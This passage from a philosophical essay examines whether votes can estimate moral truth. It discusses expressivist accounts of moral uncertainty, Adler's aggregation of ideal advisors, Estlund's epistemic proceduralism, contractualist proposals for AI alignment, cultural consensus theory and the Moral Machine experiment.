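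Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, replies that people have attitudes towards improved versions of themselves. In a simple case, Lenman wants to act as a fully informed and very clever version of himself would advise. His certainty that he ought to do something is his confidence that this improved self would want him to do it. The importance of doing it is how strongly that self would want it. For example, he is quite sure that his improved self would want him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether that self would want him to marry.

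This gives voters something to estimate, because a voter can be wrong about what she would want if she were better informed. If 80% of the people who share her values support a bill after studying it, she would probably support it too if she studied it. This evidence is weaker the less those people resemble her, so Omar would learn little from Ruth's friends.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, object that Lenman explains uncertainty about psychology but not uncertainty about morality. A person could know what her improved self would want and still wonder whether it would be right. Beddor gives the example of Ava, a student who believes that eating meat is wrong but thinks her belief might be mistaken even if it survived every improvement in her information and character. Blackburn has answered a similar objection from Andy Egan by saying that replacing a false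 belief with a true one would itself be an improvement. But as Beddor replies, this makes the account circular, because it explains moral error in terms of improvement and improvement in terms of avoiding moral error.

In 2007, Ridge tried to fill this gap by making moral certainty depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow her ideal advisor, relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues point out that falling in love would then make someone less certain of all her moral views, because her new desires would reduce the relative strength of her desire to follow the advisor. If Ridge used absolute strength instead, depression would have the same effect.

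By 2018 Ridge had given up this account. He now suggests understanding moral certainty as we do other kinds, by what a person would bet. Someone who believes in karma and tells a lie is betting that lying isn't wrong. If she would gain one unit of something she cares about when lying isn't wrong, and lose four when it is, the bet is worth taking only if she is more than 80% sure that lying isn't wrong. For someone with no such beliefs, we ask what she would choose if she had them. Ridge argues that expressivists can say this as easily as realists can.

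However, these bets depend on conditionals such as "If lying is wrong and I lie, I will suffer for it", so Ridge has to assume that expressivists can solve the Frege-Geach problem. He also mentions the philosopher James Dreier's comment that neither realists nor quasi-realists can really explain what it would be to win a bet on a fundamental moral claim. Ridge thinks both can do better than this suggests. Still, such bets measure a voter's confidence, and we would need something else to show that confident voters are more often right.

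Andrew Sepielli replies to Smith that moral judgements combine two attitudes, being in favour of something and blaming. To think an action wrong is to be in favour of blaming people for it. How strongly someone favours blaming represents how certain she is, and how severe the blame is represents importance. She can therefore be strongly in favour of mildly blaming tax evaders, and weakly in favour of severely blaming people who eat factory-farmed chicken. MacAskill and colleagues object that an evil demon could threaten to harm her family unless she favours blaming people who break promises. She would then have a strong reason to favour blaming them, but no new reason to think that breaking promises is wrong.

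Another problem arises because probabilities have a maximum of 1, which a rational person gives to any statement of the form "A or not A". Sepielli therefore says that such a person is fully in favour of "blaming or not blaming". MacAskill and colleagues argue that anyone who is not certain that breaking promises is wrong must then prefer "blaming or not blaming" to blaming. They compare this to preferring "being happy or not being happy" to being happy, which seems absurd.

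In her 2019 chapter on expressivism and normative uncertainty (abstract on PhilPeople), Julia Staffel sets expressivists two tasks: to find an attitude that comes in degrees, and to show that rationality puts suitable constraints on those degrees. The second matters especially for voting, because estimating anything from ballots requires multiplying and adding probabilities. If degrees of a moral attitude needn't obey the laws of probability, Ruth has no reason to end up at 97%.

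Beddor answers that plans are more like beliefs than desires are. A person can want two incompatible things without being irrational, but she can't rationally plan to do both. He measures the degree of a plan by the share of relevant cases in which the person would act as someone with that plan is disposed to act. He draws on an argument by Simon Goldstein that a rational person's degrees of planning obey the laws of probability. Beddor admits that much of this is open to debate, but his account can at least describe Ava's state of mind. She has a conditional plan, like someone who plans to buy groceries if the shop is open. Even on the condition that her belief survives every improvement, she is less than fully committed to blaming people who eat meat.

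MacAskill and colleagues conclude that it is surprisingly difficult, though perhaps not impossible, for non-cognitivists to account for moral uncertainty. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests giving up non-cognitivism and accepting that people have genuine beliefs about moral issues. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* instead reinterprets moral doubt as ambivalence, which is quite different from being unsure what is true. If that is correct, a voter who feels torn isn't offering weak evidence for either side, and a ballot that let her divide her vote would represent her better than one that recorded how sure she was.

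### Voting as a compromise between attitudes

Even if one of these replies works, when people disagree about a question because their basic standards differ, there will be a different estimate for each standard. Expressivists then need another reason to hold a vote. The obvious reason is that Ruth and Omar have to live under the same law, so they need a way of choosing it that gives fair weight to both their attitudes. May's argument for majority rule and the case for the Borda rule as a compromise both still apply.

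But people arguing about euthanasia don't seem to be bargaining. Pérez Carballo and Santorio claim in *Communication for Expressivists* that people who discuss such matters must presuppose a single standard on which their attitudes ought to converge. On this account, Ruth is trying to persuade Omar to share her attitude. A vote becomes useful when she has failed and the law has to be settled. Omar can then accept the result as a fair settlement and argue against it the next day, just as confidently as before. Keeping the same confidence would be irrational if the vote were good evidence by his own standards.

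Treating votes as estimates of a correct answer is still useful for the factual part of a moral question. Suppose 30% of voters would support euthanasia whatever the facts, 30% would always oppose it, and 40% would support it only if they thought the safeguards worked. Each person in the last group has a 70% chance of judging the safeguards correctly. Yes then gets about 58% of the vote if the safeguards work and 42% if they don't. In a large electorate, the result is very good evidence about whether the safeguards work, even though most people's votes didn't depend on them.

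This depends on the two fixed groups being the same size. If 45% would always vote Yes and 15% would always vote No, Yes gets 73% if the safeguards work and 57% if they don't. Yes wins either way, so we can't tell from the winner whether the safeguards work. We could still learn this from the exact percentage, but only if we knew the sizes of the groups. It would be easier to ask separately whether the safeguards work, since people whose attitude to euthanasia is fixed may still know. Some might give a false answer to help their side, but the question would at least be one of fact.

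## If a fair procedure settles what is correct

Ruth and Omar judge the same voters by different standards, and for an expressivist no further fact settles which standard is correct. Constructivists think a procedure can settle this, because people who accept the procedure that makes moral claims correct share a standard even when their values differ. Whether a vote can recover the correct answer then depends on how the vote relates to that procedure.

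In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. His example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. The just result is equal slices, and a group can secure it by having one person cut the cake and take the last slice. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but no way of running a trial guarantees this. In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for the result apart from the procedure. If people make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the winners are entitled to the money, whoever they are.

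Maximum-likelihood rules suit trials because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and each juror's vote is a noisy report of which. The cake needs no estimate, because the procedure can't go wrong. A fair bet on a roulette wheel has no correct winner to estimate until the wheel stops. If the players later disagreed about who won, they could vote, and the majority's memory would be good evidence, but only because the spin had already decided the winner.

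### Actual votes and idealised ones

A constructivist might say that an actual vote makes its own outcome correct. A parliament's decision on euthanasia then couldn't be mistaken, just as the spin of the wheel couldn't be. The majority would be right by definition, which would make the jury theorem empty. A ballot would be correct whenever it matched the majority, so even three voters who tossed coins would look competent. All three would agree, and so be correct, a quarter of the time, and otherwise two of the three would be correct. Their average competence would be 75%, although they know nothing about the question. For 601 coin-tossers it would be 51.6%.

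This view also leaves no room for criticising the outcome of a fair procedure. If a parliament voted fairly to legalise euthanasia, then to ban it, then to legalise it again, it would be right all three times, and anyone who had warned that it was making a mistake would have been wrong.

Other constructivists appeal to an idealised procedure. Rawls, for example, asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Nobody can carry out this procedure, so an actual vote can differ from its result. On this view, the correct answer again doesn't depend on the vote, and ballots may be evidence of it.

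How well a vote indicates the correct decision depends on why people's actual votes differ from their idealised ones. Suppose the correct decision on a bill is whatever most citizens would choose if they were well informed and impartial, and 60% of them would then support it. If one in five people on each side currently votes the wrong way, the bill gets 56% and passes. But suppose a false rumour has turned 30% of that 60% against the bill, while only 5% of the other 40% mistakenly support it. The bill then gets 44% and fails, and a larger electorate would make this failure more certain.

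We could test part of this by informing a random sample of citizens and asking them again. It would be harder to test what they would choose if they were fully impartial, because we would first have to agree on what impartiality requires.

### What if ideal advisors disagree?

An idealised procedure gives voters something to estimate only if it has a definite result. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, examines whether ideal-advisor accounts of morality meet this condition. These accounts hold that moral facts consist in what a community of advisors would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. Roderick Firth proposed a well-known version in 1952, in which an action is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, has unlimited powers of imagination, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is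 otherwise a normal person.

Firth's observer resembles Lenman's improved self, but ideal-advisor theorists treat moral judgements as beliefs about a fact, namely what ideal advisors would prefer. Because the moral facts consist in those preferences, an individual can be wrong about them but the advisors can't all be. Adler contrasts this with the view that moral facts consist in God's preferences, which even a unanimous community of ideal advisors could get wrong.

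The same contrast explains why Adler gives every advisor equal weight. If the advisors' preferences were only evidence of moral facts, some advisors might be better informed and deserve more weight, as the specialist did in the case of the three doctors. But on Adler's view the advisors' preferences jointly create those facts, so no advisor can be an expert on them.

The case is easiest if all the advisors must agree, because their shared ranking is then the moral truth. Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would agree. In his view, a rational desire is one whose justification other people could also recognize as a justification. If two advisors knew all the same facts and still disagreed, neither could justify her preference to the other.

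Adler thinks people can reasonably accept or reject this argument. Philosophers since Hume have often understood rationality as mere consistency, which doesn't require a justification that others would share. In Adler's example, Sarah sets aside her own position in society and still prefers much higher income taxes, because equality fits the values she and her parents have always held. Her preference is impartial and consistent, but someone with a different upbringing could be just as impartial and consistent in opposing her.

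If advisors can disagree, Arrow's problem arises inside the account of moral fact. We need a rule that turns the advisors' rankings into a moral ranking, and Adler starts with these conditions:

- If every advisor prefers one option to another, it is morally better. If every advisor thinks it at least as good, it is at least as good.
- All advisors count equally.
- How two options compare morally depends only on how the advisors rank those two. Adler calls this Independence.
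- The same pattern of rankings produces the same pattern of moral facts, whatever the options happen to be.

Unlike Arrow, Adler lets the moral ranking leave two options incomparable, which means that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He proves that if there are more than two options and the advisors could rank them in any way, only one rule, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, meets the conditions. Under this rule, one option is morally at least as good as another only if every advisor thinks so, and two options are incomparable if any two advisors have opposite preferences between them.

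Even a very large majority can produce an inconsistent ranking. Suppose one option counts as better than another whenever at least nine out of ten advisors prefer it. Eight advisors rank X over Y over Z, one ranks Y over Z over X, and one ranks Z over X over Y. Nine of them prefer X to Y and nine prefer Y to Z, but only eight prefer X to Z. The rule would make X better than Y and Y better than Z, but not X better than Z. Unanimity can't lead to this result, because if everyone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, everyone also prefers X to Z.

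Suppose the ballots in the five-ballot profile are now the settled preferences of five ideal advisors. Three rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A.

| Rule that creates the moral facts | Moral facts | What a theorist must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity Rule | B is better than C, and A is incomparable with both | One dissenting advisor can prevent a comparison |
| Majority rule | A is better than B, and B is better than C | Some patterns of disagreement are impossible for ideal advisors |
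| Borda rule | B is better than A, and A is better than C | Whether A is better than B can depend on C |

The Unanimity Rule still allows for some moral facts. Adler imagines three options that differ only in whether zero, ten, or 100,000 babies are tortured. It is hard to believe that any ideal advisor would prefer more torture. But the advisors could well disagree about whether it is worse to cause physical injury, a substantial loss of liberty, or pain, and a single dissenter is enough to prevent a comparison. If the advisors include all living people, and one person in a million would still dissent after becoming fully informed and impartial, there would be about 8,000 dissenters.

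Majority rule avoids this, but it can produce cycles, which can't be moral rankings. It works if the number of advisors is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each advisor likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The five advisors meet this condition, with A, B and C in that order. However, Adler's last condition makes it hard to use majority rule only where it works. The Unanimity Rule applies to any set of three options that advisors could rank in any way. If there is even one such set, the rule also applies to every other set of three, because the same pattern of rankings must produce the same moral facts everywhere.

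A theorist who wants fewer gaps could give up Independence and use the Borda rule. A would then be better than B without C, but B would be better than A if C is added. Adding C can legitimately change an estimate of an independent fact, but here the advisors' preferences create the facts, so adding C changes which option is better. Adler finds this odd. If a government is comparing a policy that increases happiness with one that increases liberty, whether the first is better shouldn't depend on whether the government is also considering a policy on public health.

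The most radical option is to use the strength of the advisors' preferences as well as their order. Adler doubts that any such strength exists, because we describe actions as morally better or worse than one another but don't talk about degrees of goodness or "moral satisfaction". This seems too quick, since people often say that murder is much worse than shoplifting, and Smith's argument about importance relies on such differences. Adler has a better case against comparing strength between people. It would be strange to say that regulating factory farms gives an animal-rights campaigner more moral satisfaction than it gives a sceptic, and to count this as making regulation morally better.

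Adler concludes that, if his conditions hold and ideal advisors can disagree widely enough, two options are morally comparable only when no advisor dissents from the comparison. He allows that a theorist who finds this too restrictive might reasonably give up Independence after all. He adds that expressivists may face the same problem, since a person could plan to do whatever a community of advisors would approve.

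The choice between majority rule and the Unanimity Rule affects how we interpret real votes. Suppose 60% of well-informed and impartial voters support a bill and 40% oppose it, and we think more information wouldn't change their minds. If majority rule creates the moral facts, this split is good evidence that the bill is right. If the Unanimity Rule does, it is good evidence that the bill and the existing law are incomparable, and a larger sample with the same split would strengthen that evidence. Anyone who wants to estimate what ideal advisors would prefer has to choose between these rules first, on grounds other than the votes themselves.

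### Decisions that bind even when they are wrong

In Estlund's theory, epistemic proceduralism, a fair vote can give citizens a duty to obey its outcome even if the outcome is wrong. The vote has this authority partly because the procedure tends to produce correct outcomes, but it doesn't make its outcome correct.

Estlund models democratic authority on a jury trial. After a properly run trial, the jailer has a duty not to release a convicted defendant, and other people have a duty not to punish an acquitted one themselves. Within limits, these duties hold even when the jury has made a mistake, but they wouldn't hold if courts reached their verdicts at random. Evidence, cross-examination and discussion among jurors make trials more accurate, and Estlund thinks this accuracy is essential to their authority. In Rawls's terms, he treats democracy as an imperfect procedure whose results still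 bind people.

Estlund asks only that the losing voter comply. She may form her opinions about justice by whatever method she thinks best, whereas on a simple judgement reading she should take the majority's view as evidence that she is wrong. Mulligan wanted Sally to refuse the power to set abortion policy because a large electorate was more likely to be right. On Estlund's view, Sally should not have that power even if she is more likely to be right, because other people may reasonably doubt that she is, and expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule.

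Estlund also argues against defending democracy by fairness alone. If we replaced every election with a coin toss, it would cost less and all citizens would have an equal chance of influencing the result, because none would have any. If fairness were all that mattered, we should find this just as good as voting, but nobody does. Estlund suggests that we want a procedure to take account of people's views because we expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

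A vote can be better than a coin toss even when no choice is correct. When Mulligan's friends vote on a restaurant, more of them are likely to eat where they want than if they toss a coin. One of May's conditions for majority rule is that the outcome responds to people's support, which isn't true of a coin toss. A defender of fairness can therefore reject coin tosses on the grounds that people deserve to have their wishes count, without claiming that those wishes track the truth. Equal chances aren't enough, but it doesn't follow that democracy needs correct answers.

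Estlund's own justification requires more than fairness. Everyone whose point of view counts must be able to agree that democracy has some tendency to make good decisions. Some points of view don't count, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others. We can test this requirement on the milder version of Ruth and Omar's disagreement, in which they agreed on 80 of 100 questions. Voters tended to side with both of them on those 80, and with Ruth on the other 20. In a large electorate of independent voters, the majority would be right on nearly all 100 questions by Ruth's standard and on about 80 by Omar's. Coin tosses would be right on about 50 by either standard, so both can agree that voting is better than chance.

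Ruth and Omar can agree that voting beats chance because they are judging democracy as a whole. If they considered only the 20 questions that divide them, Omar would think that voting did far worse than a coin. He might propose voting on the other 80 and tossing a coin for these 20. That procedure would be right on about 90 questions by both standards, which is more than voting gets right by Omar's standard but fewer than it gets right by Ruth's. Estlund says democracy is the most accurate of the procedures that people with acceptable views could agree on, but Ruth and Omar agree only that both procedures beat chance, not on which is more accurate.

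A defender of Estlund could say that Omar's proposal wouldn't work in practice, because people would argue about which questions belonged to the 20. That is a good reason to use one procedure for everything, including the questions that divide people, but it doesn't show that the majority is likely to be right about those questions.

Epistemic proceduralism therefore doesn't require losing voters to give up their opinions, and it can explain why a mistaken law still has authority. But it depends on there being correct answers, at least in Estlund's minimal sense, and some public reason to think that voting finds them more often than chance would. Lawyers sometimes discover evidence that a jury convicted an innocent person, so we can learn something about how often trials go wrong. It is much less clear what would show that a parliament had made the wrong decision about euthanasia.

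### Treating the fair ranking as the truth

Mulligan briefly suggests another way to connect fairness with truth. Even when a group disagrees only about tastes, he says, there is in one sense a best ranking, the one that a properly constrained voting rule would select. Perhaps each person's ranking can be treated as a noisy judgement about this fair ranking. He refers here to Conitzer and Sandholm's work on maximum-likelihood rules. If this worked, the result of every fair vote would also be an estimate of the best ranking.

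Whether the suggestion is circular depends on what the fair ranking is based on. It is circular if we define the fair ranking as the result of applying the Borda rule to the ballots people have just cast. In the five-ballot profile, that ranking is BAC. Anyone with the ballots can calculate it, so there is nothing left to estimate. If we estimated it anyway with Condorcet's noise model, we would get ABC, which is wrong by our own definition. If we used the Borda rule as our estimator, we would get the right answer, but only by repeating the calculation that defined it.

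We avoid the circle if we define the fair ranking by what everyone in a population really wants. We can then learn about it from a sample, just as a pollster estimates the result of an election. However, each ballot in the sample reports a voter's own tastes, not her judgement about the fair ranking. Suppose a population is divided in the same proportions as the five ballots, and everyone reports her tastes perfectly. The fair ranking by the Borda rule is still BAC, although nobody holds it. If the ballots were noisy judgements about BAC of the kind Condorcet described, BAC would be the most common ballot.

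Voters could judge which ranking is fair if we asked them to. Each of Mulligan's friends could write down which restaurant would be fairest to the group, given what everyone wants. These answers could be wrong, and combining them might help if the friends knew one another's tastes well. But this changes the question, as the alderman did when he asked which project would make the city happier. It would usually be simpler to ask the friends what they want and apply the fair rule.

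All these versions also assume that we know which rule is fair. Mulligan leaves this open. By Arrow's theorem, we must give up some plausible constraint, and the remaining rules can produce different rankings from the same ballots. Someone who prefers majority rule to the Borda rule will think that ABC is the fair ranking. That dispute is about values, and the noise model does not help resolve it.

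### Principles that people could justify to one another

Contractualists look for agreement on principles instead of adding up preferences. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, explains that contractualists compare the strength of individuals' reasons but don't combine the reasons of different people.

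In the example of the chatbot that advises students on applying to college, mentioning the Pell Grant lowered each high-income student's welfare by one unit. It raised average welfare if each low-income student gained twenty units, but not if each gained only two. A contractualist who measured people's reasons by these units would have the chatbot mention the grant in both cases, because leaving it out would give each low-income student a stronger complaint than mentioning it would give any high-income student. This reasoning protects minorities because the size of the majority makes no difference, but it would also require accepting small losses for millions of people to give one person a slightly larger gain.

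Several researchers want to choose principles for AI systems in a broadly contractualist way. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) starts from the idea that people with different values may still support some of the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Because AI may be a global technology, the paper looks for a consensus across borders and points to the human rights that international law already recognises.

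*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) presents a later proposal, developed with Geoffrey Keeling. Gabriel and Keeling think the common aim of making AI systems helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that its defenders don't take seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They would instead align AI systems with principles that result from fair processes. They expect such processes to produce a complete set of principles that takes account of differences between contexts.

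*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar proposal and explains what is wrong with adding up preferences. In one example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total may be a good measure of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot should generate those stories. Copyright holders might reasonably reject the policy, and the paper suggests that developers might give them a veto. It proposes that the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, so that a personal assistant and a self-driving car would follow different norms.

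On this view, annotators' choices are still useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when annotators judge whether an answer is harmless, they are usually applying a standard rather than saying what they themselves want. A system can then learn the standard from their choices. This judgement reading makes sense if people have already agreed on a standard.

The most serious objection is that there may be no possible agreement, or more than one. Suppose Ruth's and Omar's groups have to share one chatbot and are considering three policies, each of which would leave both groups better off than having no chatbot.

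| Policy | Gain for Ruth's group | Gain for Omar's group | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 |
| Y | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

X has the highest total gain. Z gives the largest gain to whichever group gains less. Y has the highest product of gains, which makes it the solution in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Both groups gain from all three policies, but moving from any one to another would make one group worse off. Their shared interest in an agreement therefore doesn't determine which one they should reach. To settle that by fairness, Ruth and Omar must first agree on what is fair.

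*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) shows how this problem can bring aggregation back. It proposes that AI systems with limited time and computing power use quick approximations to what fair deliberation would yield. An approximation can be better or worse only if there is something definite to approximate, and the paper assumes that the ideal agreement maximises "mutual benefit", which it measures by people's preferences or welfare. It allows that this might involve combining them in an unusual way, but someone still has to choose how, and in the example above, different ways lead to X, Y and Z. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version that relies on impartial deliberation. This version is closer to Scanlon's view, but also closer to Adler's problem, since impartial people might disagree too.

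One of the replies Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give to the worry about missing agreement is that AI systems could follow norms that people would agree on, even if they haven't yet. This saves the effort of negotiating and helps fill gaps in existing agreements. If Ruth and Omar have already agreed that the chatbot should protect users' privacy, we can often work out what they would say about a new kind of data. But this approach doesn't help when the hypothetical negotiation could end in X, Y or Z.

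Another reply is that many disagreements don't need a shared solution. If an AI system has little effect on anyone but its user, each group can have its own system and no one loses much. This works for many ordinary uses, but less well when people disagree about what counts as harming others, as they often do about abortion.

They also argue that people will agree more easily on principles than on a single scale for comparing all outcomes. This is plausible, since Ruth and Omar could both reject torture without agreeing on how many broken legs are as bad as one death. But principles are often easy to agree on because they are vague. Gabriel and Keeling criticise "helpful, honest and harmless" as incomplete. The complete set of principles they want a fair process to produce would have to be more specific, which would give people more to disagree about.

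Contractualism could still rule out some options without choosing among the rest. Suppose a fourth policy gave Ruth's group 13 units and left Omar's group 6 units worse off than having no chatbot. Omar could reasonably reject it, and a majority that voted for it would be mistaken by contractualist standards. But if nobody could reasonably reject X, Y or Z, a vote among those three would be like Rawls's fair bets. The result would be legitimate because the vote was fair, and the losing side would have no reason to think it had been wrong.

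## What vote data show about disagreement

As the annotator examples showed, we can't tell from the totals of a single vote whether the minority is mistaken or has different values. But when the same people answer many questions, the two explanations would produce different patterns in who disagrees with whom. Testing for these patterns requires a record of each person's answers, which secret ballots don't provide, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and from people who label data for AI developers.

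### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a large group answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and on every question a quarter of the voters disagree with the majority. One explanation is that each question has a correct answer, which every voter independently has a 75% chance of picking. In that case, a voter who mistakenly disagrees with the majority on one question still has a 25% chance of doing so on the next.

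Now suppose competence is unequal, with half the voters right 90% of the time and the other half right 60% of the time. A quarter of all answers are still wrong, but a voter who disagrees with the majority once has an 80% chance of being one of the weaker voters. Her chance of disagreeing again is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 34%.

Finally, suppose nobody makes mistakes, but a quarter of the voters have values that lead them to the opposite answer on every one of these questions. Anyone who disagrees with the majority once will then disagree every time.

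We can also compare voters in pairs. Two voters' agreement score is twice the share of questions on which they agree, minus one. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time, as two coin-tossers would, and −1 if they never agree. When there is one correct answer and errors are independent, voters with competences p and q agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Their expected score is therefore (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

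| Explanation | Chance of departing again | Agreement scores |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, equal competence | 25% | 0.25 for every pair |
| One correct answer, unequal competence | 34% | 0.64 for two strong voters, 0.16 for a mixed pair, 0.04 for two weak voters |
| Different values | 100% | 1 within a group, −1 between groups |

In each row, we can give every voter a number so that the product of two voters' numbers is their score. Statisticians call such a set of numbers a factor. With equal competence, everyone's number is 0.5. With unequal competence, stronger voters get 0.8 and weaker ones get 0.2. With different values, one group gets 1 and the other gets −1, so opposite signs indicate opposed groups. If the groups agree on some questions and disagree on others, one factor can't account for all the scores, and we need a second.

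### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists often ask people about the beliefs of their culture without knowing the answers themselves. When informants disagree, the anthropologist has to work out both the culture's answer and who knows it best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both at once, using a model related to Condorcet's jury problem.

Their model assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that informants answer independently, and that each informant is equally knowledgeable on every question. Informant i knows an answer with probability D_i and otherwise guesses among L options. Two informants then give the same answer with probability D_iD_j + (1 − D_iD_j)/L. With two options, their agreement score is simply D_i × D_j. (Romney and colleagues call D "cultural competence". Someone with a D of 0.8 on a true-or-false test is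 right 90% of the time, because half of her guesses are right too.)

Three informants are enough to solve for D. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 70% of questions, Ana and Carla on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 55%. The pairs' scores are 0.40, 0.16 and 0.10, respectively. The product of Ana's two scores divided by the third is 0.64. This is the square of her D, so her D is 0.8. The same method gives 0.5 for Ben and 0.2 for Carla. We can then estimate the answer key by giving more weight to better-informed people, as with the three doctors.

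To check the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a true-or-false quiz with 40 questions. They estimated each student's knowledge using only the agreement between students, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with estimates based on the real answers. The method also recovered the correct answers to 39 of the 40 questions, and to 37 when it used only four of the students.

The method must include a test of whether everyone shares one answer key. If they do, a single factor should account for most of the agreement, and every informant's number should be positive. Romney and colleagues look for a first factor several times as large as the second. In the quiz, it was about five times as large.

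Weller's interviews in Guatemala produced one set of answers that passed the test and one that failed. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores on the first. The other 12 failed the test even when analysed alone, so the informants didn't just belong to two cultures with different answer keys. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

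A group can pass this test despite a real conflict of values. Suppose half of a group shares Ruth's values and half shares Omar's, in the milder version of their disagreement, where they gave the same answer to 80 of 100 questions. Voters from different halves agree 80% of the time, which is a score of 0.6. The first factor is positive for everyone and four times as large as the second, even though the two halves give opposite answers to 20 questions. We would see the opposite signs only if we analysed those 20 questions separately.

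### Why a shared key may be wrong

The method got only one quiz question wrong, which asked whether the star of the film *Spartacus* had the last name Burton. He didn't, but most of the students thought he did, so their mistake became part of the key. In a more serious example from the Guatemalan interviews, 17 of the 24 people classified polio as non-contagious, so the estimated key almost certainly did too. Polio is contagious, and an informant who said so would have scored as less competent.

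The agreement scores can't reveal mistakes like these. Each score is the product of two numbers, so it stays the same if both change sign. Ana, Ben and Carla would agree with one another just as often if they were right 10%, 25% and 40% of the time instead of 90%, 75% and 60%. Romney and colleagues assume that people aren't mostly wrong. That is reasonable when the question is what a culture believes, because a culture's beliefs are what its members mostly think. But when the question is what is morally right, part of the dispute is whether people are mostly wrong. In a society where nearly everyone approved of slavery, questions about slavery could pass the test easily, and abolitionists would look like the least competent informants.

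Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a group shares a norm. That is what a conventionalist needs, but a realist also needs a reason to think the norm is correct.

Language models can also agree strongly on the wrong answer key. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied consensus theory to the World Values Survey in ten countries. They warn that a high competence score means answering like the majority, not knowing the culture better. They also gave the questions to ten language models, using prompts that steered them towards each country's views. On questions about science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but their consensus matched the people's on fewer than half the questions.

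*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of the theory that allows several answer keys in one population. That version suits divided societies better than a single key would, but we can't tell whether either key is morally correct just from knowing that a society has two.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, a website called the Moral Machine began collecting votes on which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Anyone could take part. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number of people in each group, their age, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

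The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the groups differed in age, participants spared the younger one about three times out of four. Participants were answering the question "What should the self-driving car do?", which sounds like a request for a judgement, but Awad and colleagues describe the answers as preferences.

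Nearly half a million participants also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits divided people into groups with opposite average preferences. Both men and women preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. This counts against some simple explanations of the disagreement, such as the idea that religious and non-religious people want opposite things.

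If 75% of votes favour the young, everyone may share the same values and sometimes make mistakes, or a quarter of people may firmly reject favouring the young. Each session included two dilemmas about age, which could help to test this. If everyone independently chose the young with a probability of 75%, about 6% of people would choose the older group both times. If a quarter of people always chose the older group and the rest always chose the young, 25% would. A real test would also have to allow for the other factors that varied between dilemmas.

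Differences between countries were more systematic. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, Awad and colleagues found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster, mostly in Latin America, had a stronger preference for the young and a weaker one for humans over pets. A country's position on one factor therefore helps predict its position on others, which we wouldn't expect if countries differed only through random error. But the clusters differed largely in the strength of these preferences.

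The participants were volunteers with internet access, and Awad and colleagues say their answers shouldn't be the final word on what societies prefer. Forty million decisions make random error tiny, but they don't correct for who chose to visit the site. In comments to Inside Science, Vincent Conitzer also asked who the right people to make such decisions are, which a representative sample wouldn't settle. In 2017, a German government commission said that cars must not distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues conclude that policymakers who reject a popular preference will have to explain why, but not that the commission was wrong.

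### A voting system for self-driving cars

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people to build a system that could make ethical decisions.

They first modeled each voter separately. Each model describes an outcome x by 23 features, such as the number of children or doctors in the group, and has a vector β with a weight for each feature. The outcome's score is the weighted sum β·x, plus random noise. The voter chooses x over z with probability Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They fitted the weights to each voter's choices by maximum likelihood, then averaged all the voters' weights into one summary model, because there isn't time to evaluate 1.3 million models when a car is about to crash. Finally, a voting rule picks an outcome using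 the summary model.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that plurality, Borda, Copeland and other common voting rules all select the outcome with the highest score in the summary model, so the choice of rule hardly matters at this stage. This avoids the disputes over rules described earlier, but only because averaging has already replaced voters who may have different values with noisy copies of one average voter.

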